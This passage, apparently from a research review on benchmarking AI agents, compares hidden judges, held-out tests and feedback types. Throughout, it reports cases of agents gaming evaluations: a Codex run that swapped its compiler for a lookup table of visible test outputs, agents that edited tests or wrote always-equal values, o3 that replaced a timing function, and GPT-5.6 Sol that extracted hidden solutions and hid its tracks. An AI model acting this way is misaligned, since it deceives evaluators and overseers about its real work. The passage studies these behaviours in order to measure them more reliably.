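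Errors in MLE-bench add further uncertainty. In one competition, the preparation software left out molecular structures that agents needed for the test cases, and in three others it gave agents information that revealed the answers. All four are among the 30 competitions used to test AIRA2. Brilliantov and colleagues corrected these errors for their comparison with other published systems, but the five selection gaps in the table come from the original versions.

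### Comparing the remedies

Testing each submission on many hidden seeds reduces the luck in each score, and therefore in the best one. If scores from single NetHack games have a standard deviation of 350 points, averaging 16 games per submission cuts the expected luck in the best of 311 submissions from about 1,000 points to about 250. Using several seeds also makes it much harder to fit a robot's program to the test, because the program has to work in several different episodes. However, with 16 seeds the judge has to run 16 times as many episodes.

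Evaluators must also decide whether to change the seeds between submissions. Fixed seeds make comparisons fairer because every program faces the same easy and hard cases, but an agent can gradually fit its program to them. New seeds prevent this but make comparisons noisier. Evaluators can avoid this tradeoff by using fixed hidden seeds to guide the agent during the run and new ones to measure the result.

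This luck is the main reason for keeping separate data. If the best of 60 equally accurate lists is scored again on 1,000 new messages, its expected score drops from 73.4% to its true accuracy of 70%. Zou and colleagues use separate data in the revised FML-bench. The agent sees only validation results for 100 steps, and then they test the program with the best validation result once. For the six agents, the average difference between validation and test improvements was between 0.025 and 0.045, while average test improvements ranged from 0.13 to 0.19. The differences are large enough to matter when comparing agents, although they include cases where the test improvement was larger as well as cases where the validation result was inflated.

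A separate set used only to choose the final program seems less valuable, since it made little difference in AIRA2 once the search data were fixed and hidden. The winning program's score on that set is also the highest of many, so the set cannot replace an untouched test set.

Brilliantov and colleagues tried three ways of reducing the selection gap for independent attempts, with a 12-hour limit.

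| Change | Chosen submission | Best submission | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 |
| Strict written rules for validation | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 |
| A fixed validation split with hidden labels | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 |
| A shared baseline program and validation method | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 |

None of these clearly improved the chosen submission, and the team cautions that the experiment was too small for firm conclusions. The shared baseline had the smallest gap mainly because the best submission got worse. A small gap is also a poor goal by itself because an agent that makes only one submission has no gap.

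The hidden split's result is surprising given that AIRA2 gained 15 to 20 points from its protocol. One possible reason is that Brilliantov and colleagues' attempts were independent, so a false score could spoil the final choice but not misdirect later attempts. In AIRA2, later programs build on earlier ones with high scores. The experiments also used different models and time limits, and in both, hiding a validation split left less data for training. The comparison suggests that reliable scores matter most when the agent uses them to decide what to do next.

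Another remedy is to count the last submission instead of the best. An agent that submits 60 equally accurate lists would get 70% on average, because nobody has picked the last one for its high score. But an agent that sees its scores can submit its best list again at the end, and the list will get the same lucky score on the same 1,000 messages. The walking robot would likewise have kept its 301.5. The rule works only when the judge draws new cases each time, as in NetHack, and even then the final score depends on a single noisy evaluation.

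Scoring the last submission also makes experiments riskier near the end of a run. If time runs out just after the agent submits a failed idea, it gets no credit for a better program it submitted earlier. Yang and colleagues' game competition avoids this by counting the best version, but that makes the score depend partly on luck again.

Requiring a clear improvement, as the Ladder does with its margin, removes some of that luck. NatureBench, a set of tasks taken from papers in the Nature family of journals, lets an agent request scores without limit and counts the best one. But according to Brilliantov and colleagues, the agent counts as surpassing the published result only if its normalised gain is above 0.1. A fixed margin can still fail if the scores are noisy enough or the agent submits often enough.

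For most tasks, a better rule is to let the agent nominate one submission and change its nomination at any time during the run. The judge then scores only the final nomination, on many new cases. The agent can take risks until the end without losing its best work, and a lucky score during the run helps it only if the program that earned it is good.

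## Whether a hidden judge stops agents from fitting the visible checks

Scoring an agent's nominated submission on new cases gives evaluators a fair final score, but it comes too late to help the agent do better work. The case for letting a hidden judge answer during the run is that its verdicts keep the agent working on the task instead of on its own tests. That argument has five premises:

1. The checks an agent can run locally cover only part of the task.
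2. An agent that works to improve its results on those checks drifts away from the rest of the task.
3. The judge's hidden tests cover more of the task.
4. When the judge reports a failure, the agent repairs the general fault behind it.
5. Limits on the judge's answers keep it from becoming one more visible check.

There is strong evidence that local checks are incomplete, but little evidence that agents repair the general fault. A judge that returns verdicts is of little use unless agents make that repair.

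### SpecBench and the tests that combine features

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) measured how far visible tests can mislead. It set agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a parser for a simple data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines). For each task, the agent receives a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, each checking one feature. The hidden tests, 93 on average, combine features, and the agent never learns its score on them. For a database, separate visible tests check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a hidden test may do all three in one query. The specification requires these combinations, and the team's own solution to each task passes both sets of tests.

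Visible scores were close to 100% in most settings, but hidden scores varied widely. With Anthropic's Claude Code, the gap between them averaged 43 to 48 points under all three search methods. The gap also tended to be larger for bigger programs. Its 90th percentile, which only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size (the paper's abstract gives 28). Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in this relationship (R² = 0.21). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

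These results show that an agent can pass nearly all its local tests and still be far from finishing the task. They don't show how large the gap would be in an ordinary software project, because Zhao and colleagues deliberately left combinations of features out of the visible tests.

### Inability or gaming

Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking", which means raising a measured score without doing what the task's author wanted. But an agent that isn't gaming the tests can also produce a gap. Suppose each feature of a program works in 95% of situations, and a hidden test needs five features to work together. If the faults are independent, the program passes 95% of the single-feature tests but 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the combined ones. This 18-point gap would grow with code size if larger programs have more features that must work together.

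Several of the SpecBench results fit this explanation. Weaker models had larger gaps. In the selection of programs the team read, deliberate exploits were rare. A much more common fault was features that worked separately but could not share information. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code could not find columns that came from a joined table.

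A compiler that nobody had fitted to SpecBench's visible tests also did worse on the hidden ones, passing 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.6 had written this 186,000-line compiler under human supervision, using a different suite of more than 900 tests. Nearly all the difference between the two scores came from invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The suite used in development contained only valid programs. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking as well, but it looks more like an ordinary gap in testing. The result still supports using an independent judge, because the hidden tests caught a class of faults that the development suite had missed.

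In one run, the agent clearly gamed the visible tests. OpenAI's Codex agent first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version had no compiler and instead looked up answers in a 2,900-line table, which the agent had made by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler and storing the outputs. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search method kept it because its visible score was higher. A fall in the hidden score while the visible score rises is much stronger evidence of drift than a gap between the two scores alone.

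An earlier study by the same team, reported in the same paper, tracked this process over 100 steps as three models each tried to speed up small GPU programs. The public score was the speed of the program on its own, and the private score was the speed of training a whole model with it. The difference between the public and private success rates grew from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Some of this difference may be harmless. Doubling the speed of a program that takes up 1% of training time shortens training by only 0.5%, which measurement noise could hide. Having the agents review their own work for signs of gaming did not reliably help. When they did this after each improvement, the rate of public gains without private benefit fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the GPU programs but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm problems.

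The best way to tell whether an agent lacks information or ability is to show it the missing tests. Zhao and colleagues did this by adding tests of combined features to the visible set. The database's gap shrank from 35 points to 9, the C compiler's grew by 25 points, and several others barely moved. The database task has only 11 hidden tests, so its improvement amounts to about three tests. Still, the mixed result matters because a judge's verdict can help only if the agent could fix the fault once it knew about it.

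### Gains that disappear on new cases

SpecBench's hidden tests are harder than its visible ones by design. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) has 25 tasks in which coding agents build or change other agents, and five of them remove most of that difference in difficulty. In these five, the coding agent starts with a working agent and tries to raise that agent's score on an existing benchmark. It can submit versions during the run and receives scores and short feedback on a set of development cases. The evaluators then test the version with the best development score on held-out cases from the same pool.

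Across five models, the chosen versions gained an average of 13.1 points on the development cases and 1.8 on the held-out ones. Luck in the best score probably explains part of the difference. The five tasks average about 22 development cases each, and a pass rate near 50% on 22 cases has a standard error of almost 11 points.

The code is stronger evidence that the agents fitted the visible cases. The team found such fitting in 14 of the 25 runs. On the PinchBench benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Pro built an agent that searched each task for keywords and followed instructions written for the kinds of task it had seen. This agent gained 59.4 points on the development cases and lost 15.1 on the held-out ones.

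Ten other tasks require building a complete agent from scratch, with two development cases. Eleven runs scored at least 90 points on those two cases but averaged 9.9 on six held-out ones. One of these runs had hard-coded the two development cases. But inability seems to matter more on these tasks than fitting the visible cases. Across all the traced runs on these tasks, 58% of the held-out trials failed a basic validity check, nearly always because the program crashed or timed out.

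Removing the visible cases would be a poor remedy. Wang and colleagues varied the number of development cases on two of these tasks, running each setting three times.

| Task | Held-out score, no development cases | Two cases | Four cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating scientific PDFs | 0.0 | 34.3 | 33.2 |
| Turning documents into slides | 4.2 | 33.5 | 15.2 |

The agents needed some examples to produce anything that worked. Increasing the number from two to four didn't help, but three runs are too few to conclude that more examples do harm.

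A smaller study, *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026), found similar fitting by software that improves agents automatically. After a program called GEPA rewrote an agent's instructions, the agent's pass rate on the tasks used for the rewriting rose from 62.5% to 70.8%. When the researchers added new tasks, it passed 54.5% of the enlarged set, against 56.8% for the original agent. These last two percentages fit 24 and 25 successes in 44 attempts, so the scores alone prove very little. The rewritten instructions are more convincing evidence, because they had grown from five lines to 103 and appeared to include details of particular tasks. The researchers work for a company whose own optimiser came first in the comparison.

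### Tests that no honest program can pass

If a test contradicts the specification, an agent can pass it only by ignoring its instructions, so inability can't explain a pass. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made such tests for *ImpossibleBench* by altering two coding benchmarks. Where a function should return 4 for some input, for example, they either changed the test to expect 5 or kept the original and added a second test that expected 5. They told the agents to follow the specification, to leave the tests unchanged, and to stop and point out any test that was wrong.

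In the October 2025 results, GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong, but only 2.9% of the equivalent LiveCodeBench tasks, which involve a single short program. Some agents edited the tests anyway. Others wrote values that compared as equal to anything, or programs that tracked how often a test had called them and changed their answer on the second call.

Hiding the tests cut the cheating rate to near zero, but it also lowered the agents' success on the unaltered tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored that success, though they could still write code aimed at a particular test. So there are good reasons to hide the tests used for scoring and to give the agent other tests it can read.

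Repeated feedback made cheating slightly more common. When agents could submit several times and learn which tests had failed, their average success on the original SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and their cheating rate on tasks with two conflicting tests rose from 33% to 38%. Agents could read these tests, so a hidden judge might not have the same effect. But an agent that keeps failing may well become more willing to look for a way around the tests. Giving agents the option to stop and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tests from 54% to 9%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

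METR's June 2025 report covered tasks that agents could have done honestly, and it found far more cheating where they could see the scoring code. Zhong and colleagues cite one example in which OpenAI's o3 replaced the function that tells the time in order to trick the scorer.

More recent models still cheat. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 and found the highest cheating rate of any publicly tested model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. The model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to cover its tracks. METR's estimate of how long a task the model could complete, measured by the time a person would need, ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR did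 not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

Cheating doesn't seem to rise or fall simply with a model's ability. The British government's AI Security Institute found no clear trend on one of its evaluations and concluded that how a developer trains a model matters a good deal. None of these tests used ImpossibleBench's tasks, so they cannot show whether models today would cheat on those tasks more or less often than models did in 2025.

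A language model that reads the agent's work can also detect gaming. *EvilGenie* (2025) compared this method with hidden tests and found that the model was very good at finding clear cases and that hidden tests added little. This may not hold for larger programs. On ImpossibleBench's short tasks, language models caught 86–89% of the cheating, but on its SWE-bench tasks they caught only 42–65%. In one SWE-bench task, an agent kept an outdated setting that the false test required and explained it as "backward compatibility", and the model reviewing its work accepted the explanation.

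### Telling agents that a held-out set exists

Hidden tests might change how an agent works even if it never receives a score from them. The recitation experiment in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, from July 2026, gives some evidence of this. Claude Code and Codex each had three runs of up to an hour to write a program that identifies the Quran verses in a speech transcript and splits the transcript by verse.

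In the first study, the score came from the same 258 recordings that the agents worked on. Codex's programs had an average error of 0.007 and Claude's 0.078. Codex had memorised answers to individual recordings. Its three programs contained 19, 39 and 41 hard-coded verse numbers, while Claude's contained none. The two agents' scores had been fairly close until Claude stopped, after 12 or 13 experiments.

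In the second study, the researchers held out 107 recordings and told both agents that memorising the others would not help. They also removed the correct answers from the failure reports and isolated each run from the rest. This time none of the programs contained verse numbers.

Codex still worked hard to improve its visible score. In two of its three runs, its error fell to about 0.008 on the visible recordings but was roughly ten times as high on the held-out ones. This did not make its programs worse at identifying and dividing verses, where Codex's held-out error averaged 0.085 and Claude's 0.121. The researchers had expected Codex's method to transfer badly, and they describe its last gains on the visible recordings as "wasted effort, not poison". Codex's full score was worse than Claude's because one of its programs mistook a recording of something else for a recitation. Only two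 held-out recordings tested for this, so this mistake added 0.5 to the program's error.

An agent can therefore fit its visible checks closely without getting worse at the task. This weakens the claim that optimising local checks causes drift, at least when the agent has no answers to copy.

We can't tell from the experiment whether the announcement itself made the difference, because the researchers changed four things at once. Removing the answers from the failure reports may have been enough, since Codex had been copying those answers. The researchers propose a follow-up that changes only what the agents know about the held-out set.

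### How much more the judge covers

A judge can also miss faults. In *BackendForge*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) had agents build 56 web services, each from a written specification, and began with 7,250 hidden tests. They used AI agents to look for required behaviour that these tests missed. They kept a new test only if their own reference solution failed it and a reviewing agent confirmed that the specification required the behaviour. They then corrected the reference solution.

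This added 640 tests, an increase of about 9%, and roughly halved the best results. GPT-5.5 had passed all the original tests on 31 services, but 15 of those failed the larger set. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 33 services to 10 and lost first place to GPT-5.5. The drop was so large because a service counted only if it passed every test.

If the original tests had served as a judge during the run, GPT-5.5 would have received feedback that those 15 faulty services were finished. This could be worse than no feedback, because an agent has little reason to keep checking its work after the authoritative score reaches 100%.

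A hidden judge can cover more cases if its tests systematically vary the visible ones. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) describes a system that writes an agent's instructions from a specification and hides 30–60% of the tests. The hidden tests include reworded requests, values exactly at a limit (such as an order that just qualifies for a refund) and pairs of inputs whose outputs should differ in a known way. An agent that has learned only the wording of the visible tests will probably fail some of these. But all the tests come from one specification, so any requirement its author forgot will be missing from both the visible and hidden sets.

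### Whether agents repair the general fault

Hidden tests can reveal failures that visible tests miss, but an agent can't use them to correct its work if it never sees the results. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), language models wrote programs and could revise them after a visible test failed. Depending on the method, between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed all the visible tests failed hidden ones. One program for checking web addresses passed every visible test but failed hidden tests with encoded characters and several levels of subdomain. In another part of the experiment, all 55 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's programs passed the visible tests on the first attempt, so the model made no revisions and would have made none with more rounds of the same feedback. Five of those programs failed the hidden tests.

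A judge that reported those five failures would at least have given the model a reason to look again, though what the model would have done next is less certain. In ten AgentSWE tasks, the coding agent adds features to an existing program and receives written feedback on its two development cases. In eight of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ten runs, this feedback explicitly identified a requirement that the program violated, but the final version still violated it on the held-out cases.

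An experiment to measure what the judge's feedback adds should give two groups of agents the same task, tools and time, and give feedback to only one group. *Trace2Eval* (2026) describes a similar comparison, in which the researchers had the same model revise the first version of each piece of work under two conditions. The model received either criticism based on the judge's scoring rubric or only the original request again. The average score rose in every setting even without feedback, and feedback added a further gain. Without the no-feedback condition, the researchers would have credited the judge with improvements that came from a second try.

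García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*, varied the feedback in four steps. Agents wrote control software for five simulated devices, such as a tank that must fill and drain safely. Seven models each tried every task three times under every condition, for a total of 420 runs. One model's results were:

| What the agent could learn during the run | Successful runs out of 15 |
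|---|---|
| Nothing, with a single attempt | 4 |
| Results of its own builds and tests | 4 |
| Also whether it passed the hidden tests | 8 |
| Also details of the hidden failures | 10 |

For this model, local tools alone made no difference, but the judge's answers seemed to help considerably. With 15 runs per condition, the difference between 4 and 8 could easily be chance. The difference between 4 and 10 is less likely to be, although the runs cover only five tasks.

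Neither experiment shows that the agents fixed the cause of a failure rather than only the failure reported to them. In the firmware study, the same tests supplied the feedback and measured success, so an agent could score as well with either kind of fix. *Trace2Eval* has the same problem because its criticism came from the scoring rubric. Bertran and colleagues scored their agents on separate data, but they did not compare them with agents that received no feedback.

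The missing experiment needs a third set of tests. All agents would have the same local checks, and half of the agents would also receive verdicts from the judge. The evaluators would then score every agent on tests that none of them had received feedback from. SpecBench's C compiler task has 299 hidden tests, enough to use half for the judge and the rest for the final score. If the agents with a judge did better than those without one on the judge's half, but no better on the other half, they would have fitted their work to the judge's tests.

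### What rationing can protect

A hidden judge can become another visible check if agents can submit to it without limit, as happened in the fluid-flow task during the development of *EdgeBench*. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) classifies that case and four others from the same benchmark by what the agent exploited.

| Task | What the agent exploited | Would a small submission budget have helped? |
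|---|---|---|
| Fluid flow | Errors returned by the judge | Yes, because rebuilding the answers took over 400 submissions |
| NetHack | Luck over 311 attempts | Yes, because fewer attempts mean less luck |
| Walking robot | A random seed that the judge reused | Only until the agent had worked out the seed |
| Program synthesis | A directory exempt from the cheating checks | No |
| Stock market | Data available on the web | No |

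The last column is inferred from how each exploit worked, since nobody has rerun these tasks with smaller submission budgets. It suggests that rationing protects against agents that learn from many of the judge's answers, but does little about flaws in the test itself. A strict budget also gives the agent fewer chances to correct its mistakes.

Evaluators can avoid some of this conflict by replacing tests as agents use them up. In production, the system in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* makes a hidden test visible once the agent fails it, then revises the agent to pass it. Passing that test afterwards may show only that the agent can handle that one case, so the developer has one fewer hidden test. A judge that returns verdicts also gradually uses up its tests, so developers who rely on the same judge for months will need new ones.

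## Test failures, experimental results and expert judgements as feedback

How much an agent learns from a hidden test depends partly on what the judge tells it about the result. In the complaint task, even an agent given a list of the messages it mislabeled would have to work out why it got them wrong. A customer-service manager who read the same messages might explain that the agent keeps missing complaints phrased as sarcastic praise. That explanation applies equally well to new messages.

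### What each kind of feedback tells the agent

| What the agent learns | Example | Cost | Reliability | Typical misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That something failed | "Wrong answer" from a contest judge | One run of the tests | As good as the tests, and a pass does not prove the work correct | Guessing until something passes |
| Where it failed | The input of a failing test, or a line number from a compiler | Little more than a bare verdict | Usually right about the case, but gives no cause | Adding a special rule for the reported case |
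| How the world behaved | A simulator's record of a robot's movements | Time in the simulator or laboratory | True of that simulator and that trial, and often noisy | Tuning the work to one simulator or seed |
| How good the work is | 52.3 out of 100 | One run of the whole evaluation | Depends on how well the scoring formula matches the goal | Small changes that suit the formula |
| Why an expert would reject it | A reviewer's comments on a draft | High from a person, much lower from a model | The explanation may be wrong even when the rejection is right | Satisfying the wording of the comment |

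*ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a test of how language models revise programs, distinguishes feedback that locates a fault from feedback that shows how to repair it. A compiler locates only syntax and type errors, and tests locate faults in the code they run. Neither shows the model what to change. An expert reviewer can locate a fault and show how to repair it, while a novice often just repeats the error message and may suggest a wrong repair.

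Experimental results require more of the agent, because it must judge for itself whether they are good. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for Interactive World Modeling from Embodied Videos* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents videos of robots and people handling objects. Each agent had to build a simulation of the scene and program a robot to repeat the task in it. It could run the simulation and revise its work, but it could not see the exact measurements or the criteria for success. GPT-6 Astra reproduced the sizes of objects more accurately than Claude Opus 5, with an average error of 1.6 cm against 3.1 cm, but its robots completed the task in only 10.7% of cases, against 16.0% for Claude. An agent that checks only whether its simulation resembles the video could therefore spend its time improving the resemblance without making the robot better at the task.

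Written criticism is the hardest kind of feedback to check, because a fluent explanation may describe a fault that doesn't exist. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) try to solve this by requiring evidence. They trained a model called Arbiter to read a programming-contest problem and a candidate program, run its own tests, and return a verdict and a diagnosis. If Arbiter rejects a program that compiles, it must also write a small generator that produces an input on which the program should fail. The evaluators can then test that input against a correct solution.

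Arbiter produced a valid failing input for 62.7% of the incorrect programs in two benchmarks. Such an input proves that the program is wrong, even if the official tests missed the fault, but not that Arbiter's explanation of the fault is right. Deng and colleagues do not score the explanations directly.

### Does measuring learning require rich feedback?

*EdgeBench* argues that a benchmark without rich feedback cannot measure learning, because an agent learns during a run only if it gains information in that run and uses it to do better. If the environment returns nothing informative, any improvement must come from further thought, what the model already knew, or luck. If the agent does not improve, it may be unable to learn or may have had nothing to learn from.

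This is a good argument for some informative feedback, but it does not show that the feedback must come from the judge. Bertran and colleagues' agents made good progress with one-bit answers and their own training data. The argument for detailed feedback from the judge is strongest when the agent has no training data of its own, as in the examination-paper task.

Critics can object that a benchmark with detailed feedback measures obedience. If a judge tells an agent that its report lacks a table of costs and the agent adds one, the score rises, although the agent may have learned nothing it could use elsewhere. Acting on criticism is still a useful skill, and professionals need it too, but following a specific instruction is much easier than finding the fault.

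Detailed feedback can also give away the answer. Benchmarks differ widely in how much they disclose:

- In the *Continual Learning Exam*, an agent that fails learns which broad category of requirements it failed. The individual requirements stay hidden.
- Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AgencyBench*, use a language model to play the part of a user. If an agent meets six of ten requirements, this simulated user returns the other four with the reasons for each failure.
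- For the expert comments in *ConvCodeWorld*, GPT-4o sees the correct program beside the agent's program and describes what needs to change. Han and colleagues checked that these comments did not leak the correct code.

In *ConvCodeWorld*, GPT-4's success rate rose from 46.0% to 92.5% over ten rounds of feedback from compiler messages and expert comments. A comment can describe the right method without quoting any code, so some of this gain may come from GPT-4 implementing a solution that the comments had already described. The ten extra attempts probably helped too.

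A better way to tell whether an agent has learned from feedback or only followed it is to withdraw the feedback and give the agent a new task where the same lesson applies. An agent that learned to look for sarcastic complaints would label new messages more accurately, while one that only corrected the labels it was told about would not.

### How component scores guided the gravitational-wave run

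In the gravitational-wave task from *EdgeBench*, the judge's five component scores show the agent where its work is weak but not what is wrong with it. The agent, GPT-5.5 running in Codex, worked with data from the Hanford and Livingston detectors.

The agent's first valid submission scored 42.8 out of 100. The component scores showed that its estimate of the colliding objects' speed and separation was poor. Within the first 11 submissions, it replaced a noisy estimate of the signal's frequency, which raised that component's score from 51 to 64 and the total to about 47. It then worked on the signals themselves. For example, it centred its time window on the moment of the collision, which improved the Hanford waveform and both spectrograms. This phase took 40 submissions, seven of which were useful, and brought the best total to 52.3.

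After about four hours, broad changes to the signal processing had stopped helping. Speed and separation scored 64.2 out of 100 and made up 30% of the total, so perfecting them could add 10.7 points (0.30 × 35.8), compared with about 8 for the Hanford waveform, which scored about 47 and made up 15%. *EdgeBench* identifies speed and separation as the main bottleneck. The agent stopped revising its whole analysis and concentrated on calibrating the masses in its model of the two objects.

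In the next hour, five of its 17 submissions brought useful improvements, compared with 27 of 224 over the whole run. The component rose by 24.8 to 89.0, which accounts for the entire 7.4-point rise in the total, from 52.3 to 59.7.

An agent that saw only the total score, without the breakdown, could probably have found the same bottleneck, but with more submissions. The five components come from separate output files, so the agent could have changed one file at a time and checked how the total changed.

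The agent then raised the Hanford waveform from about 47 to 95 by correcting its timing and fitting the remaining errors, which added another 7.2 points. The final total was 67.0.

| Component | Weight | Final score | Points still missing from the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford waveform | 15% | 95.0 | 0.8 |
| Livingston waveform | 15% | 57.1 | 6.4 |
| Hanford spectrogram | 20% | 42.7 | 11.5 |
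| Livingston spectrogram | 20% | 44.7 | 11.1 |
| Speed and separation | 30% | 89.0 | 3.3 |

The spectrograms account for more than two-thirds of the missing points, although most of the gain in the last seven hours came from the Hanford waveform. Component scores show where points are missing, but not how hard they are to get. The agent may have tried to improve the spectrograms and failed, since most of its late changes did not help.

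It is less clear how much the agent learned about gravitational waves. *EdgeBench* acknowledges that calibration and parameter search earned a substantial score without producing a coherent end-to-end analysis. The judge compared every submission with the same published results, so an agent could raise its score by adjusting masses and timings until its curves matched. Running the final program on data from a different collision, with no further feedback, would show how much of the improvement carries over. Measuring how much the component scores helped would require comparing groups of runs with and without them, since a single run can only illustrate how an agent uses them.

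### The Continual Learning Exam

*Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, October 2026) compared agents with and without a diagnosis on 120 professional tasks. Each task is a sequence of five assignments in the same job, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. In one task, the agent works for a team that makes computer chips. It reviews which bug fixes affect the team's chip, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, checks the chip's security and writes a notice to customers.

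One trial allowed a single submission per level, with no diagnosis. In the other, an agent that failed learned which category of requirements it had failed and could revise its work and submit once more. The researchers ran both trials with 17 combinations of model and supporting software, including these five:

| Agent | Levels passed, one submission | Levels passed, second submission after diagnosis | Change in points |
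|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 42.2% | 47.7% | +5.5 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0% | 40.2% | +13.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6-Sol | 27.8% | 33.2% | +5.3 |
| Hermes-Agent with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.8% | 27.3% | +5.5 |
| OpenClaw with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.3% | 10.0% | −1.3 |

Sixteen of the 17 agents did better in the trial with a diagnosis, and the median gain was 5.33 percentage points. *Continual Learning Exam* states that this comparison measures the combined effect of the diagnosis and the extra attempt. The extra attempt alone may account for part of the gain, as it did in *Trace2Eval*. A trial in which agents submit a second time after being told only "failed" would separate the two effects.

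Each trial was also a separate, complete run, so part of any difference is chance. OpenClaw with DeepSeek passed 68 levels in one trial and 60 in the other. A second submission cannot undo a pass, so the drop suggests that two runs of the same agent can differ by at least eight levels. The agent may also have drawn bad lessons from the feedback and applied them to later tasks.

The sequence of levels further complicates the comparison. Levels an agent never reaches count as failures, so one successful revision can lead to several more passes. The trials also used different amounts of computing. In the trial with a diagnosis, Claude Opus 5 cost about 75% more and Claude Sonnet 5 used more than twice as many tokens.

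The later levels could in principle test whether agents apply earlier lessons or only follow hints. Sonnet 5 completed all five levels of 23 tasks with the diagnosis and of eight without it. But it could receive a diagnosis at every level, so these figures do not measure how well it would have done once the help stopped.

### Comparing one kind of feedback with another

Deng and colleagues compared two sources of feedback more directly, using problems from the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics. The model GPT-OSS-120B wrote and revised programs, with at most 50 official submissions per problem. Its expected score was 334.6 points with feedback from the contest judge and 385.5 with Arbiter's verdicts, diagnoses and failing inputs. Only the second score was above the gold medal threshold.

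This comparison is good evidence that an imperfect explanation can be more useful than an authoritative verdict. However, Arbiter is a second model that uses its own computing time to test each program, and it was trained using 20,000 programs that contest judges had scored. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the whole system and doesn't isolate the value of the written diagnosis.

Detail in feedback seems to matter much less for easier faults. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) tested how well a model repaired small faults that the researchers had put into Java programs.

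| Feedback | Logical faults repaired | Compiler faults repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 86% | 92% |
| Test results | 82% | Not tested |
| Compiler messages | Not tested | 94% |
| Human feedback | 74% | 78% |

The difference between simple feedback and test results was not statistically significant, probably because the faults were small enough for the model to find once it knew the program was wrong. But an olympiad program can fail because its whole method is unsuitable, and a bare verdict does little to help the model discover this.

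More detailed feedback also fails to help if it doesn't address the difficult part of the problem. *PROBE* (2026) found that compiler feedback reduced compilation failures but changed the rates of crashes, timeouts and wrong answers little. A missing import is easy to fix once the compiler reports it, while a runtime error message may reveal almost nothing about a faulty algorithm. The same may be true for people. In *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (2026), students solved their assignments at very similar rates whether they received one of three kinds of written feedback or only compiler errors.

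Detailed feedback therefore seems most useful when an agent could repair a fault but can't find it. The small gain from failure details in García-Carrasco and colleagues' firmware experiment only weakly supports this.

The choice of feedback can also change which model appears best. Han and colleagues tested 21 models under nine combinations of compiler messages, test results and comments, and the rankings varied. Models that solved problems in the fewest rounds did not always solve the most problems by the end. A ranking based on one kind of feedback is weak evidence about how the same models would perform with another.

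### Using rubrics and model judges in place of experts

Experts can't review every draft from hundreds of long runs, so evaluators ask them to write a rubric, a list of criteria for good work, and a language model checks each submission against it. For the *Continual Learning Exam*, more than 50 professionals wrote 16,125 criteria, each with an expected result and the evidence needed to verify it. The judge is an agent that opens the submitted files, looks for that evidence and decides whether each criterion is met. The experts do most of their work at the start, and each later review needs only computing time. In *ConvCodeWorld*, simulating feedback comments cost about 1.5% as much as human annotation.

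To find out whether such a judge is a good substitute, researchers have people grade a sample of the same work. The simplest measure is the share of decisions on which the two agree, but this can be misleading when most decisions are the same. If a person and a model each pass 90% of criteria at random, they will agree 82% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

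In that example, an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Li and colleagues report a kappa of 0.93 between their model judges and human experts on 50 tasks. To check the simulated user's explanations, they had four experts write their own reasons for the failures in 50 runs, and four others rate how well the model's reasons matched. The average rating was 4.69 out of 5.

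The judge in the *Continual Learning Exam* agreed with human graders on 96.86% of 732 criteria. When it graded the same work three times, it gave the same answer every time on 553 of 556 criteria. This shows that the judge is consistent, but it could still repeat the same mistake.

Even a low error rate on single criteria can matter, because an agent must satisfy every criterion to pass a level. Suppose the judge wrongly failed 3.1% of satisfied criteria, independently of one another. Perfect work would then pass a first level with 19 criteria about 55% of the time, and a fifth level with 37 criteria about 31% of the time. Claude Opus 5 passed 79% of first levels with one submission, so the errors can't be both this frequent and independent. They may be concentrated in a few ambiguous criteria, or the judge may be more likely to accept bad work than to reject good work. Agreement on whole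 submissions would be a more useful measure than agreement on single criteria.

### What happens when agents revise against a rubric

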